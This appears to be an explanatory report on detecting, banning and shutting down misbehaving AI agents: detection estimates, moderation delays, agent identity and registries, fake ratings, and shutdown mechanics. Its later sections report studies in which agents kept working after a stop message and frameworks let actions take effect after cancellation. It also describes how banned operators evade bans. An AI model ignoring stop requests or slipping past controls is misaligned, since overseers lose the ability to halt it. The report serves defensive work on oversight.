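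Measuring a removal rate requires an estimate of how many agents there are, including those that no detector has found. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish a similar estimate, the recall of their automated moderation, which is the share of rule-breaking items that it catches.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared these estimates for the second half of 2025. TikTok reported a recall of 94%, Instagram 73% and Facebook 52%. By Facebook's own estimate, its automated moderation misses nearly half of what it should catch. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, after rounding. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it can be this high because nearly all posts follow the rules. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules and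 software misses 480 of them, it can still be right about more than 99.9% of all posts.

YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for its users' content. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures, since automated flagging first detected 96.5% of the videos it removed in late 2024. YouTube may have calculated recall differently from the other platforms. Outsiders can't check any of these estimates without knowing how each company chose its sample.

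Random samples work poorly when misbehaving agents are rare. If one account in 100,000 is a misbehaving agent, a random sample of 10,000 accounts will contain none about 90% of the time. Ecologists counting fish in a lake have a similar problem. They solve it by catching two batches and checking how many fish appear in both.

The same method works with two detectors. Suppose one looks for suspicious payments and finds 400 agents, and another looks for suspicious messages and finds 300, including 120 that the first also found. The message detector has therefore found 30% of the payment detector's agents. If it also finds 30% of all agents, there are 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 in total. Together the detectors have found 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different agents, so 420 remain unseen. In general, the estimated total is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap.

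This works only if the detectors are independent, meaning that an agent found by one is no more likely than any other agent to be found by the other. But an agent that is careless about payments is probably careless about messages too. The detectors then overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low. At the extreme, suppose another 1,000 agents use stolen accounts with normal payment histories and write messages that look ordinary. Neither detector finds any of them, so all three counts stay the same. The estimate is still 1,000, but the true total is 2,000 and 1,420 agents are unseen.

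The volunteers who traced OpenAI's wiki agents to other sites would have had this problem. Many of them searched for the same published names and phrases, so a large overlap between their lists would not have shown that they had found nearly everything.

False alarms push the estimate in the other direction. If 100 of the 400 accounts flagged by the payment detector and 60 of the 300 flagged by the message detector are innocent, and none of these innocent accounts were flagged by both, the correct estimate is 300 × 240 / 120, or only 600 agents. The defenders should therefore check the flagged accounts before using the formula. They can also run harmless test agents and count how many each detector catches, although this shows only how well the detectors find agents that behave like the test ones.

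### How much faster removal helps

Social media posts do much of their harm early, whereas the earlier examples treat every day of an account's life as equally harmful. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates that a post takes 24 minutes to attract half of its total reactions on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and almost nine days on YouTube.

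They modelled harmful posts as a chain in which each post prompts further harmful posts. If each post directly prompts *n* others on average, and *n* is below 1, a single post leads to a chain of 1/(1 − *n*) posts on average, including itself. This is the same sum as in the return formula, with posts in place of accounts. Removing every harmful post after a fixed time lowers *n*, which shortens the chain.

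Schneider and Rizoiu estimated *n* from tweets on two topics. For posts with the hashtag #climatescam, the typical value was 0.75, so one post led to a chain of four. Removing each post after 24 hours would lower *n* to about 0.65 and the chain to about 2.8, reducing harm by 29%. For nationalist posts under #americafirst, *n* was 0.44, and the same removal would reduce harm by 13%.

Removing a post after 24 hours can still limit its spread on Twitter, even though half of the direct responses to a typical #climatescam post came within eight minutes. In the model, about 14% of direct responses arrive after the first day. Each response that removal prevents would have prompted others, so removal has a larger effect on posts that spread well. The estimate assumes that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way, and that the platform finds every harmful post in the chain.

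*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used records of content that five platforms had removed as illegal in the EU during 2024 to estimate the average time from posting to removal. The estimates were 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

These averages don't rank the platforms fairly. More than 90% of YouTube's records concerned copyright, for which the average was 276 days, compared with 12 days for hate speech. Platforms classify over 99% of the content they act on as breaking their own rules rather than the law, so the records cover a small and unusual part of their work. The records also omit illegal content that the platforms never removed.

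Truong and colleagues then simulated the spread of illegal posts among about 10,000 accounts, using a network of real Twitter followers. When posts stayed up for less than nine hours on average, removal cut the amount of illegal content in users' feeds, the number of times people saw it and the number of people who saw it by 95–100%. When the average was one day, the number of views and the number of viewers each fell by only about 60%. When the average exceeded 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the amount in circulation.

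The 60% is much higher than Schneider and Rizoiu's 13–29%, partly because it is based on an average removal time of one day rather than a fixed deadline of one day. Truong and colleagues assumed that a post has the same chance of removal in every hour, so with an average of 24 hours, half of the posts are gone within 17 hours. The copying formula above uses the same assumption. The assumption fitted the real records reasonably well for short delays, but more posts than expected survived for a very long time.

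Evidence from Facebook also suggests that removal within a day can come too late. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined posts from around the time of the attack on the US Capitol. Removed posts in its baseline period were last visible a median of 21 hours after publication, by which time most had already attracted much of their attention. After the attack, Facebook took nearly a week to implement a policy change. The delay probably kept 995 posts online for several extra days. They received more than two million reactions, shares and other engagements in that time, and eventually removing them prevented less than 1% of the engagement they would otherwise have had.

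Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as the EU's deadline, but Truong and colleagues note that the DSA sets no fixed limit and requires platforms to act "expeditiously". A deadline would leave much of the delay unchanged anyway. Most platforms already report a median response of under 24 hours after being notified, so much of the time before removal probably passes before anyone notices the content. A strict limit could also push reviewers to remove lawful posts.

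How quickly an AI agent needs to be stopped depends on what it is doing. Answers on DseWiki could help other agents within seconds, so much of their use would have happened even if they had been removed within an hour. An agent that sends one fraudulent email every hour does roughly the same harm in its tenth hour as in its first, so stopping it halfway through a day prevents about half of that day's harm.

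### The quality of the EU's moderation database

Truong and colleagues could measure these delays because the DSA requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision in the EU to a public database. Each record, called a statement of reasons, includes the grounds for the decision and whether software was involved. A similar database of agent shutdowns could be valuable, but the EU's experience suggests that it's possible to collect many records and still learn little from them.

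Researchers can test the records without seeing the posts behind them. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) proposes checking whether the figures in a report add up, whether they agree with other sources for the same period, and whether they are consistent with earlier reports. The second check is possible because platforms must also publish summary reports, which should match the database.

Trujillo and colleagues compared the 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' summary reports. The EU had just introduced standard templates to make the reports easier to compare. Facebook's two totals for actions it took on its own initiative under its own rules were fairly close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content, but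 the database contained only 170,000. X reported 21 million, but the researchers found no matching records.

Records also arrived late. X submitted almost nothing for the first eight weeks of the period, and half of its statements arrived more than 30 days after the decision. TikTok's median delay was nearly 18 days. Such delays may not matter for retrospective research, but a regulator responding to a sudden wave of misbehaving agents would be relying on data that was weeks old.

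Some of these problems date back to the database's launch. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) found in *The DSA Transparency Database* that, for the first 100 days, X claimed to have made every decision on the day the content appeared and without any automation. They considered this very implausible, especially because X's own report described extensive automation.

Such weaknesses make it hard to interpret even a clear result. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from the months around the European elections of June 2024. They found no meaningful change in moderation, but couldn't tell whether the platforms had carried on as usual or had changed it in ways the database didn't show.

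More complete reporting would not solve every problem with the database. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it was poorly designed for its purpose and lacks key data for monitoring the spread of illegal content. Truong and colleagues recommend adding the time when a platform detected the content or was told about it, the number of people the content reached, and a way to link decisions about the same account without identifying its owner. Without that link, nobody can use the database to calculate how often offenders return.

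### Measures for agent shutdowns

A database of agent shutdowns could include those details from the start. The measures below would be enough to judge whether shutdowns are working, if whoever publishes them explains how they counted.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Time until detection | From the agent's first harmful action to the first alert | Earlier actions may come to light later |
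| Time until the last action | From the decision to stop the agent to the last action by any of its copies | Some copies may be missing from the logs |
| Harm after the decision | Messages, edits, payments or break-ins between the decision and the last action | Victims may not report it |
| Share returning within 30 days | Operators seen again within 30 days, divided by all operators stopped | Operators may return unrecognised |
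| Agents still active | An estimate from random samples or two independent detectors | The detectors may have the same blind spots |
| Wrongful shutdowns | The share of mistakes in a random sample of all shutdowns | Reviewers may repeat the original mistake |

The time until an agent's last action is a stricter test of a shutdown than the time it takes to press a switch. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI blocked its tests within about a day, but nine days later it found a model version it had missed. If that version had been acting until then, the time until the last action would have been about ten days instead of one.

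The share that returns should be based on operators rather than accounts where possible, because an operator who replaces one banned account with 50 has returned once. It should also exclude operators who were stopped too recently to have had the full follow-up period. Suppose a platform stops 100 operators in June and 100 more in the last week of July, then calculates the share that returns within 30 days on 31 July. If 30 of the June group returned within 30 days and five of the July group have returned so far, combining the groups gives 35 out of 200, or 17.5%. The June group's 30% is the better estimate because most of the July group's 30 days have yet to pass.

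Thirty days is long enough to catch most quick returns. But some groups stay away much longer, as the Emotet botnet did, so a platform should check the same operators again after a year.

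## Giving agents an identity that a ban can attach to

An operator can replace one banned account with 50 because new accounts are easy to get. A ban lasts only if a new identity takes more money or effort than it is worth to the operator, or if the ban applies to a person or company that the operator can't easily replace.

Suppose an agent earns its operator $2 a day from spam, and a site takes five days on average to ban it. Each new account is worth about $10 to the operator, who will keep buying accounts at 10 cents each but would lose money at $20. If the site took only one day to ban the agent, an account would be worth $2, so a price of $3 would be enough to make spamming unprofitable. An honest agent that stays for a year needs only one account, so even the $20 price works out at about five cents a day.

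This calculation applies only to operators who want a profit and pay their own costs. A government's propaganda office may pay almost any price, and a thief uses somebody else's account.

### From a label on each copy to a limit on each owner

The narrowest option is an identifier for each instance. Under a standard called SPIFFE, a system checks a running program and issues it a short-lived certificate, so two copies of the same agent have different certificates. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature way to authenticate agents. The identifier helps an operator find the copy that went wrong, but an outside site gains little from banning that copy because the operator can start another in seconds.

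Signed web requests identify the service behind an agent. Most websites now recognise a bot by its network address, which cloud customers share, or by a line of text naming the program, which anyone can copy. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a more reliable method, known as Web Bot Auth:

1. The operator creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
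2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the name of the site, the operator's web address, the current time and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature against it. It can keep the key to check later requests.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed a message to that site, not who runs the agent or whether it is harmless. The site recognises the operator by its web address, so changing the keys doesn't remove a ban. But Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon its address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

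One signature can also cover many customers. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs its agents' browser traffic with one key for the whole service, although Amazon plans to give customers their own keys, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). A site that blocked the shared key would block everyone who used the service. Cloudflare, which handles and filters traffic for many websites, describes the general problem in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026): a website sees the intermediary and not the user behind it. Cloudflare's partial answer, a Hashed User ID, lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). How long a ban on that account kept the user out would depend on how easily they could open another with the agent's provider.

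A site may also need proof that a particular person or company authorised the agent. Agents often act through a user's own login, so the site can't tell them apart from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that agents should identify themselves as agents and prove what the user has allowed them to do. For example, a traveller might allow an agent to spend up to $400 on one flight. If the agent gives part of the work to a helper, it should pass on only the permissions the helper needs, such as permission to search for flights but not to pay for them.

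*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces this chain of authority from the user through the operator, the agent and its helpers to the tools they use. It argues that every significant action should be traceable to a person who can dispute it afterwards. Such a chain would also help a site decide whether to ban the user, the operator or one faulty helper. Existing technology handles a single handover of authority well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking longer chains.

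Registration connects the agent to an operator whose identity the registrar has checked, perhaps by requiring a company number or an official document. A registry that accepts everyone does nothing to stop a banned operator from returning. South describes this weakness in an earlier approach to connecting agents with outside tools. It let any program register itself and obtain credentials, which produced large numbers of anonymous clients.

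A deposit adds a financial penalty to a ban. Unlike a fee, it costs an honest operator little, since the operator eventually gets the money back. But it makes wrongful bans more harmful. If the platform kept a $50 deposit from every account flagged by the detector that caught 9,000 agents and wrongly flagged 9,900 other accounts, it would collect $945,000, of which $495,000 would come from the wrongly flagged accounts. A platform that keeps the money also has a reason to ban more accounts, so an independent party should hold the deposits.

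The last option is to limit how many identities each operator can have. With a limit of five, Moltbook's 17,000 owners could have registered at most 85,000 agents instead of 1.5 million, and an owner who wanted 88 agents, the average, would have needed 18 owner records. Such a limit needs a serious identity check, or owners will open more records.

### One agent's ban and attempted return

Marlow, a hypothetical company, has an agent that buys concert tickets for customers. A registrar checks Marlow's company number, takes a $500 deposit and allows it three agents. Marlow publishes a public key at its web address, and the registrar issues a signed endorsement of that address.

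A customer authorises the agent to buy two tickets for up to $150. The agent sends a signed request to a ticket site, which checks the signature, the endorsement and the customer's permission before selling the tickets. A month later, the agent reserves hundreds of seats it has no customers for, so nobody else can buy them. The site blocks Marlow's address and sends its records to the registrar. After hearing Marlow's side, the registrar keeps the deposit and withdraws the endorsement.

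Marlow first tries a new key, but the site still recognises the address. It then buys another domain name for about $10 and publishes a key there. The new signature is valid, but the new address has no endorsement, and the registrar turns Marlow down because it recognises the company number. Marlow could form another company and pay a second deposit, or rent an endorsement from someone else. It could also send the agent through an ordinary browser with no signature, which costs nothing.

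The registrar made the ban much harder to escape, but only because the ticket site reported the offence and required an endorsement. Web Bot Auth provides neither the reporting nor the endorsement requirement. Meunier and Major let each site decide whom to trust, and their protocol gives sites no way to share their assessments of an agent with each other.

### Blocking known offenders or admitting only known agents

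A site can block agents it knows to be bad, or it can admit only agents it has approved. A blocklist lets in Marlow's second address because nobody has complained about it yet, while an approved list keeps that address out until somebody vouches for it. Approval is therefore the better defence when new identities are easy to create, but it makes honest newcomers wait.

Even an approval list can't stop an agent that the site mistakes for a person. The site could refuse all unsigned requests, but ordinary browsers don't sign theirs, so it would also lose its human visitors.

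A missing signature is also weak evidence that a bot is harmful when most bots don't sign. Suppose a site receives 900 well-behaved bots and 100 harmful ones, and none of the harmful ones sign. If 2% of the well-behaved bots sign, 982 bots are unsigned and about 10% of them are harmful, almost the same share as among all the bots. If 95% of the well-behaved bots sign, only 145 bots are unsigned and 69% of them are harmful. A missing signature would then be a good reason for closer checks, but not for an automatic ban.

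Adoption in 2026 is much closer to the first case. Meunier and Major state that most web requests carry no signature. Rijo's explainer reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, but Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls the work experimental. Google advises sites to keep network addresses as their main check. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, and that few of them carry a signature so far.

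Signatures can still help before most agents have them, especially when an honest operator doesn't know that its agent is misbehaving. If OpenAI's agents had signed their edits to DseWiki, the moderator could have known in June whom to contact. OpenAI would have had to sign all outgoing traffic automatically, because an agent that is ignoring its restrictions may not use the approved route.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends combining two kinds of control. When an agent declares itself, the service should check who operates it and what the user has allowed it to do, and refuse it if it has no signature. But some agents will work through a customer's own browser and look just like the customer, so for consequential actions the service should also use spending limits, ask the customer for fresh confirmation, and provide a receipt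 and a way to undo the action. These controls limit the damage even when the service can't tell who is acting.

### What happened in an open registry of agents

Identities in the ERC-8004 registry are easy to verify but cheap to create. The registry runs on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to register an agent there, and other users can rate it. The ratings are meant to let an agent check a stranger's record before doing business with it.

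For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every agent registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of the registrations (15,607 of 32,343), and the top 1% of wallets (blockchain accounts) owned 58.5% of the agents. Some large owners were platforms that registered agents for other people, so the owner of a wallet with many agents doesn't necessarily run them all.

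The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but it can check only the wallet that submits the rating, and one person can have many wallets. To look for linked reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to the wallet that first sent it money. They flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source, including across blockchains, but excluded sources that were automated programs on the blockchain.

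| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as linked | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
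| Typical cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged group was only about 45 wallets, but it had submitted nearly all the ratings. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers were a larger share of all reviewers but wrote less than half of the ratings, so most agents still had at least one rating after those were removed. Among Ethereum agents with ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged ratings lowered the typical score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, it raised the typical score by about nine, so flagged reviewers did not always push scores up.

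A shared source of money suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since a company might fund the wallets of many unrelated customers. The 90.6% on Base is therefore the share of reviewers with a suspicious connection. The share who were Sybil identities (many identities under one party's control) could be lower, or higher if some parties funded each of their wallets from a different source. The larger groups also reused scores and labels as they moved from agent to agent, which Xiong and colleagues consider more consistent with automation than with independent reviews.

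Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment the study looked for, so they were very unlikely to have been paying customers of the agents they rated.

Ratings were also very cheap to manipulate. An agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* out of 100 needs *n*(90 − *m*)/10 more perfect ratings to reach an average of 90. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more, which would cost about one cent on Base. The typical agent needed only one more perfect rating. The median Base agent with payments that the researchers could trace had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating.

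Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake, perhaps through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose. They would also limit the combined influence of wallets funded from the same source. They haven't tested these changes, and a determined person could probably find separate sources of funding, though that would cost more than just opening another wallet.

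Every identity in this registry was verifiable, in that nobody could act as a particular wallet without its private key. A site can therefore recognise a wallet when it returns, but it can't tell how many other wallets the owner has. Web Bot Auth has the same limitation, since an operator can have as many web addresses as it likes. Identities become scarce only when somebody limits the supply, for example by checking company records or demanding a deposit. For a ban to last, identities must be both verifiable and scarce. If they were scarce but easy to copy, a banned operator could pretend to be someone else.

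### Anonymity and proofs that reveal less

A permanent identifier makes bans easier, but it also makes it easier to track someone across websites. If a person's agent signs every request with the same key, websites could combine their records and learn what that person reads, buys and complains about. A journalist or a patient may have good reasons to prevent this, even if they have never broken a rule.

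Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual and suggest having it represent a company or role instead. This protects the customers of a large agent service, because they all share its identifier. It does less for someone who runs an agent alone, since the agent's web address may identify its only user.

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way for an agent to prove that it has passed a check without revealing which agent it is. An organisation called an anchor examines the agent's operator and issues a signed endorsement. The agent then gives the website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the agent has a valid endorsement from that anchor without revealing whose endorsement it is.

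The proof includes a code that depends on the endorsement, the website and the current period. If an agent uses the same endorsement twice on one site during that period, the code will be the same and the site can refuse the second attempt. The code is different on another site, so the two sites can't use it to connect the visits. After accepting the proof, the site gives the agent an anonymous credential with a limit on its use.

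If a wiki allowed 20 edits a day for each credential, an agent with one endorsement could do limited damage, but an operator with 50 endorsements could make 1,000 edits a day. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this problem, which arises when registration is cheap and checks are weak. An anchor could make extra endorsements harder to get by verifying that the operator is a registered company or by charging a fee of, say, $100.

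This privacy prevents the site from banning a particular agent, because it can't link the agent's visits through the credential. The site also can't tell the anchor which customer caused the trouble. Rescorla and Barnes present this as a deliberate trade-off. Their proposal is at an early stage and hasn't had much security analysis. Anonymous credentials seem well suited to reading public pages or making a few edits, where a limit is enough. But for moving money or changing someone else's data, a site will usually need a way to find out who was responsible.

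### Who might be shut out, and who would control access

Strict registration could exclude many harmless developers. A student testing an agent may not have a company, and a volunteer archiving old websites may not be able to afford a deposit. Toot.wales's $100 charge shut out agents that were unwilling to follow the rules, but it also shut out Arkady, an agent that seemed willing to follow them.

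Sites can reduce this problem by requiring more evidence only for riskier actions. An unknown agent might read freely and make five edits a day, while one with a deposit could make 500. Different anchors could also accept different evidence, so a developer without a company could qualify by paying a fee or owning a domain. But the easiest route will also attract banned operators, so its limits have to be low enough that using it repeatedly isn't worthwhile.

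Another risk is that a few companies will decide which agents can use the web. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which checks signatures across its network and requires operators to register before it treats their traffic as verified. Cloudflare began testing a system for charging crawlers on the same day it added these signatures to its verified bots programme. A company in this position can profit from controlling access as well as from stopping abuse.

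In June 2026, Google, Shopify and browser makers backed another Cloudflare protocol, PACT, for establishing trust in agents on its network, according to *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026). *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) says PACT is meant to verify legitimate access by people as well as agents. A mistake in such a system could therefore affect human visitors.

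Web Bot Auth itself doesn't require a gatekeeper. Any site can fetch a key and check a signature, and the operator doesn't need prior permission. The danger comes from the approval lists that companies build on top of it. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that sites could choose from several independent anchors with published policies, much as browsers rely on a limited number of organisations to certify websites.

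That reply only partly resolves the objection. If there are few anchors, one anchor's refusal can shut an agent out of much of the web. If there are many, operators may have to register repeatedly, which is hardest for small developers. South warns of a similar problem if every vendor builds its own identity system. As a compromise, many anchors could apply a few common rules, and operators could have a right of appeal to someone outside the anchor.

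### Stolen and rented identities

A banned operator can also use someone else's identity, as strangers could have done with Moltbook's exposed keys. A stolen signing key produces valid signatures, so the site may punish the victim. Deposits would make this worse, because the victim could lose money as well as the account.

Owners may also rent out their identities, as the resellers of access to Anthropic's models did with their accounts. ERC-8004 even lets an owner transfer an agent's registration to another wallet, so a buyer could acquire a clean record without earning it.

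A deposit discourages renting out an identity more than it discourages theft. An owner who expects to lose $500 when the renter gets banned will charge at least that much, and a limit on new identities keeps the owner from doing this often. Theft calls for different precautions, such as keeping the key in hardware that won't release it and watching for sudden changes in use, but such hardware doesn't help if someone takes control of the machine. Before keeping a deposit, a registrar should therefore ask whether the owner caused the harm, profited from it or ignored warnings.

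### Standards and law in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* lists April 2026 as the target for sending the main specifications for final review. The group missed that target by at least four months, because it didn't adopt the signing protocol as its own draft until 1 September. Companies have been using earlier versions.

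Even the finished standard won't provide everything a lasting ban needs. The group's charter excludes reputation, the identity of an agent's user, and methods for distinguishing unsigned bots from people, so other groups would have to add these. Rescorla and Barnes published their anonymous scheme in July as an individual proposal, which the IETF has not adopted. In November, a new coalition that includes Cloudflare brought the wider problem of agent identity to the IETF, but the coalition hasn't named its members, according to Rijo.

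The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage when Otsuka and colleagues published their survey in April 2026. Its cybersecurity centre had issued a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus but no instructions for implementing them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started a separate agent standards initiative in February.

The same survey found no American federal law on AI identity, and no country with a legal framework for deciding who is liable for an autonomous agent's actions. The European Union's AI Act has transparency rules that were due to apply from August 2026, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Under such rules, people can learn that they are dealing with a machine without learning who runs it. The EU is also introducing digital identity wallets, but it designed them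 for citizens rather than agents.

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, after its cybersecurity agency issued guidance covering identity spoofing. Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no binding obligations. An operator banned under one country's rules might therefore be able to continue operating from another, unless websites and registrars in both countries recognise the same evidence of its identity.

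## Making a shutdown reach everything an agent has started

An operator who agrees to shut down an agent may not stop everything it has started. The agent may already have launched helper agents, queued jobs, scheduled tasks and passed copies of its credentials to other programs. Some of this work can continue on other companies' machines after the agent stops. A shutdown also cannot undo completed actions, such as sending an email.

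### Following one shutdown order

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent starts two helpers at nine in the morning. One runs on the retailer's own server and compares prices, using a copy of the main agent's credentials. The other runs on a logistics company's machines and books deliveries, using a credential that company issued. The main agent also schedules a $4,000 payment to a supplier with the retailer's bank, to go out at six that evening. At noon the retailer discovers that the supplier is a fraud.

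The retailer could ask the main agent to stop, end its process (the running program), revoke its credentials or delete its registration. People may call any of these a shutdown, but each has a different effect.

| Action | Main agent | Price helper | Delivery helper | Payment at six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the main agent to stop | Stops if it complies | Continues unless the main agent stops it | Continues unless the main agent stops it | Goes ahead unless the main agent cancels it |
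| End the main agent's process | Stops | Continues if it is a separate program | Continues | Goes ahead |
| Revoke the main agent's credentials | Runs, but can't use services that check them | Runs, but can't use services that check them | Continues with its own credential | Goes ahead unless the bank checks again |
| Delete the registration | May continue | May continue | Continues | Goes ahead |

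Even if the retailer does all four, the delivery helper may keep running and the payment may still go through. The bank accepted the instruction at nine and may have no reason to check the agent's credentials again at six. The retailer has to cancel the payment with the bank and ask the logistics company to stop its helper. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general pattern in which owners lose access to the means of controlling their agents as those agents work across more organisations.

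Deleting the registration could even make things worse, because the retailer would lose its record of the agent's helpers and tools. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving each agent one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired), so that an operator can withdraw the agent's authority and keep the records.

How much a shutdown can prevent also depends on timing. The retailer can still cancel the $4,000 payment at noon only because the agent scheduled it nine hours ahead. By one minute past six, the retailer may not know whether the money has left. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a request can time out with its outcome unknown, and that revoking access can't recall information somebody has already received. A contributor to Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026) therefore suggests building delays into critical operations and limiting the size of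 single payments.

### Whether agents stop when asked

Asking an agent to stop is the easiest option, and sometimes the only one available to a website or server the agent is using. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents comply.

In one experiment, agents logging in to a server saw a notice that it was off limits to automated programs. Four of the five models tested withdrew in 66 of 80 trials between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini withdrew every time, GPT-4o in 15 of 20 trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 of 20. The fifth model, Llama 3.3, mostly failed to engage with the task. In a smaller test, GPT-4o usually ignored the notice when told in its instructions that the server's owner had authorised the work.

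Agents were much less likely to stop once they had started. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a message to halt while they were checking a server's disk space, memory and workload. They carried on in all 40 trials, running about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the message when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same server.

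In a further test, six models worked on a simulated task and stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%). Most of those stops came from Gemini, which stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models stopped in only eight of their combined 100.

Munirathinam then added a program that read every tool result before the agent did and ended the run as soon as it found the stop message. It worked in all 120 trials and never stopped a run by mistake in 60 trials without a message. Munirathinam acknowledges that this success was built in, since the agent had no choice about stopping. The program also can't stop an agent that runs outside it, so the operator must be willing to install it.

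These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently, but the case for enforcement doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Server operators usually can't tell which model they are dealing with, so they can't know whether a request to stop will work. Training every agent to obey such messages would let a malicious website halt any agent that visited it.

### Stop controls that let actions through

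An operator has more power than a website because it can cancel the agent's run in the software that manages it. But cancelling doesn't always stop an action that is under way. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Each had at least one set-up in which an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Typically, the framework stopped waiting for a tool without stopping the tool itself.

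Approval steps had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, if the agent had started two actions at the same time and only one needed approval, the other went ahead during the pause. For example, the agent could email a customer to confirm a refund while an operator was still deciding whether to allow it.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find the limits of this problem. Pausing for approval held back every action except those in the step already under way. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, but none of the 331 unrelated actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

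This matters in practice only if models propose such combinations. GPT-4o proposed them in 14% of runs on ten tasks written to make them possible, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 4%. On more natural customer-service tasks, models tended to make changes one at a time, so the problem is probably rarer in everyday use.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that every action must pass through before it takes effect. SoundGate holds an action until somebody decides on it, and it refuses any action from a cancelled run. In Khan's tests it blocked every failure he had found and added about a millisecond to each change. It protects only against actions that pass through it, so a tool that could write directly to a shared folder might bypass it.

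Helpers at another company are harder to cancel. Agents can delegate tasks to each other through a protocol called A2A and connect to tools through another called MCP. According to a comparison in *Airlock* (2026), an operator using A2A has to cancel tasks one by one, with no guarantee of success, and a program that receives a cancellation through MCP doesn't have to stop. If the retailer cancels the delivery helper's task, a reply confirming the cancellation doesn't prove that the bookings have stopped.

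### Revoking delegated and delayed work

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what it would take to prove that nothing more can happen on the retailer's authority. Their method has three parts:

1. The system that issued the authority permanently records that it has ended. Nobody can create new credentials or helpers under it after that.
2. Each service that can act on the authority, such as the bank, sets up a block. The block rejects any later action that relies on the old authority, even if the agent scheduled it beforehand.
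3. Each service reports what it accepted before the block, and the operator accounts for every job still in transit between services.

With such a block in place, the bank would reject the payment at six. The shutdown's result can be complete, incomplete or unknown. If the logistics company doesn't answer, the result stays unknown however long the retailer waits.

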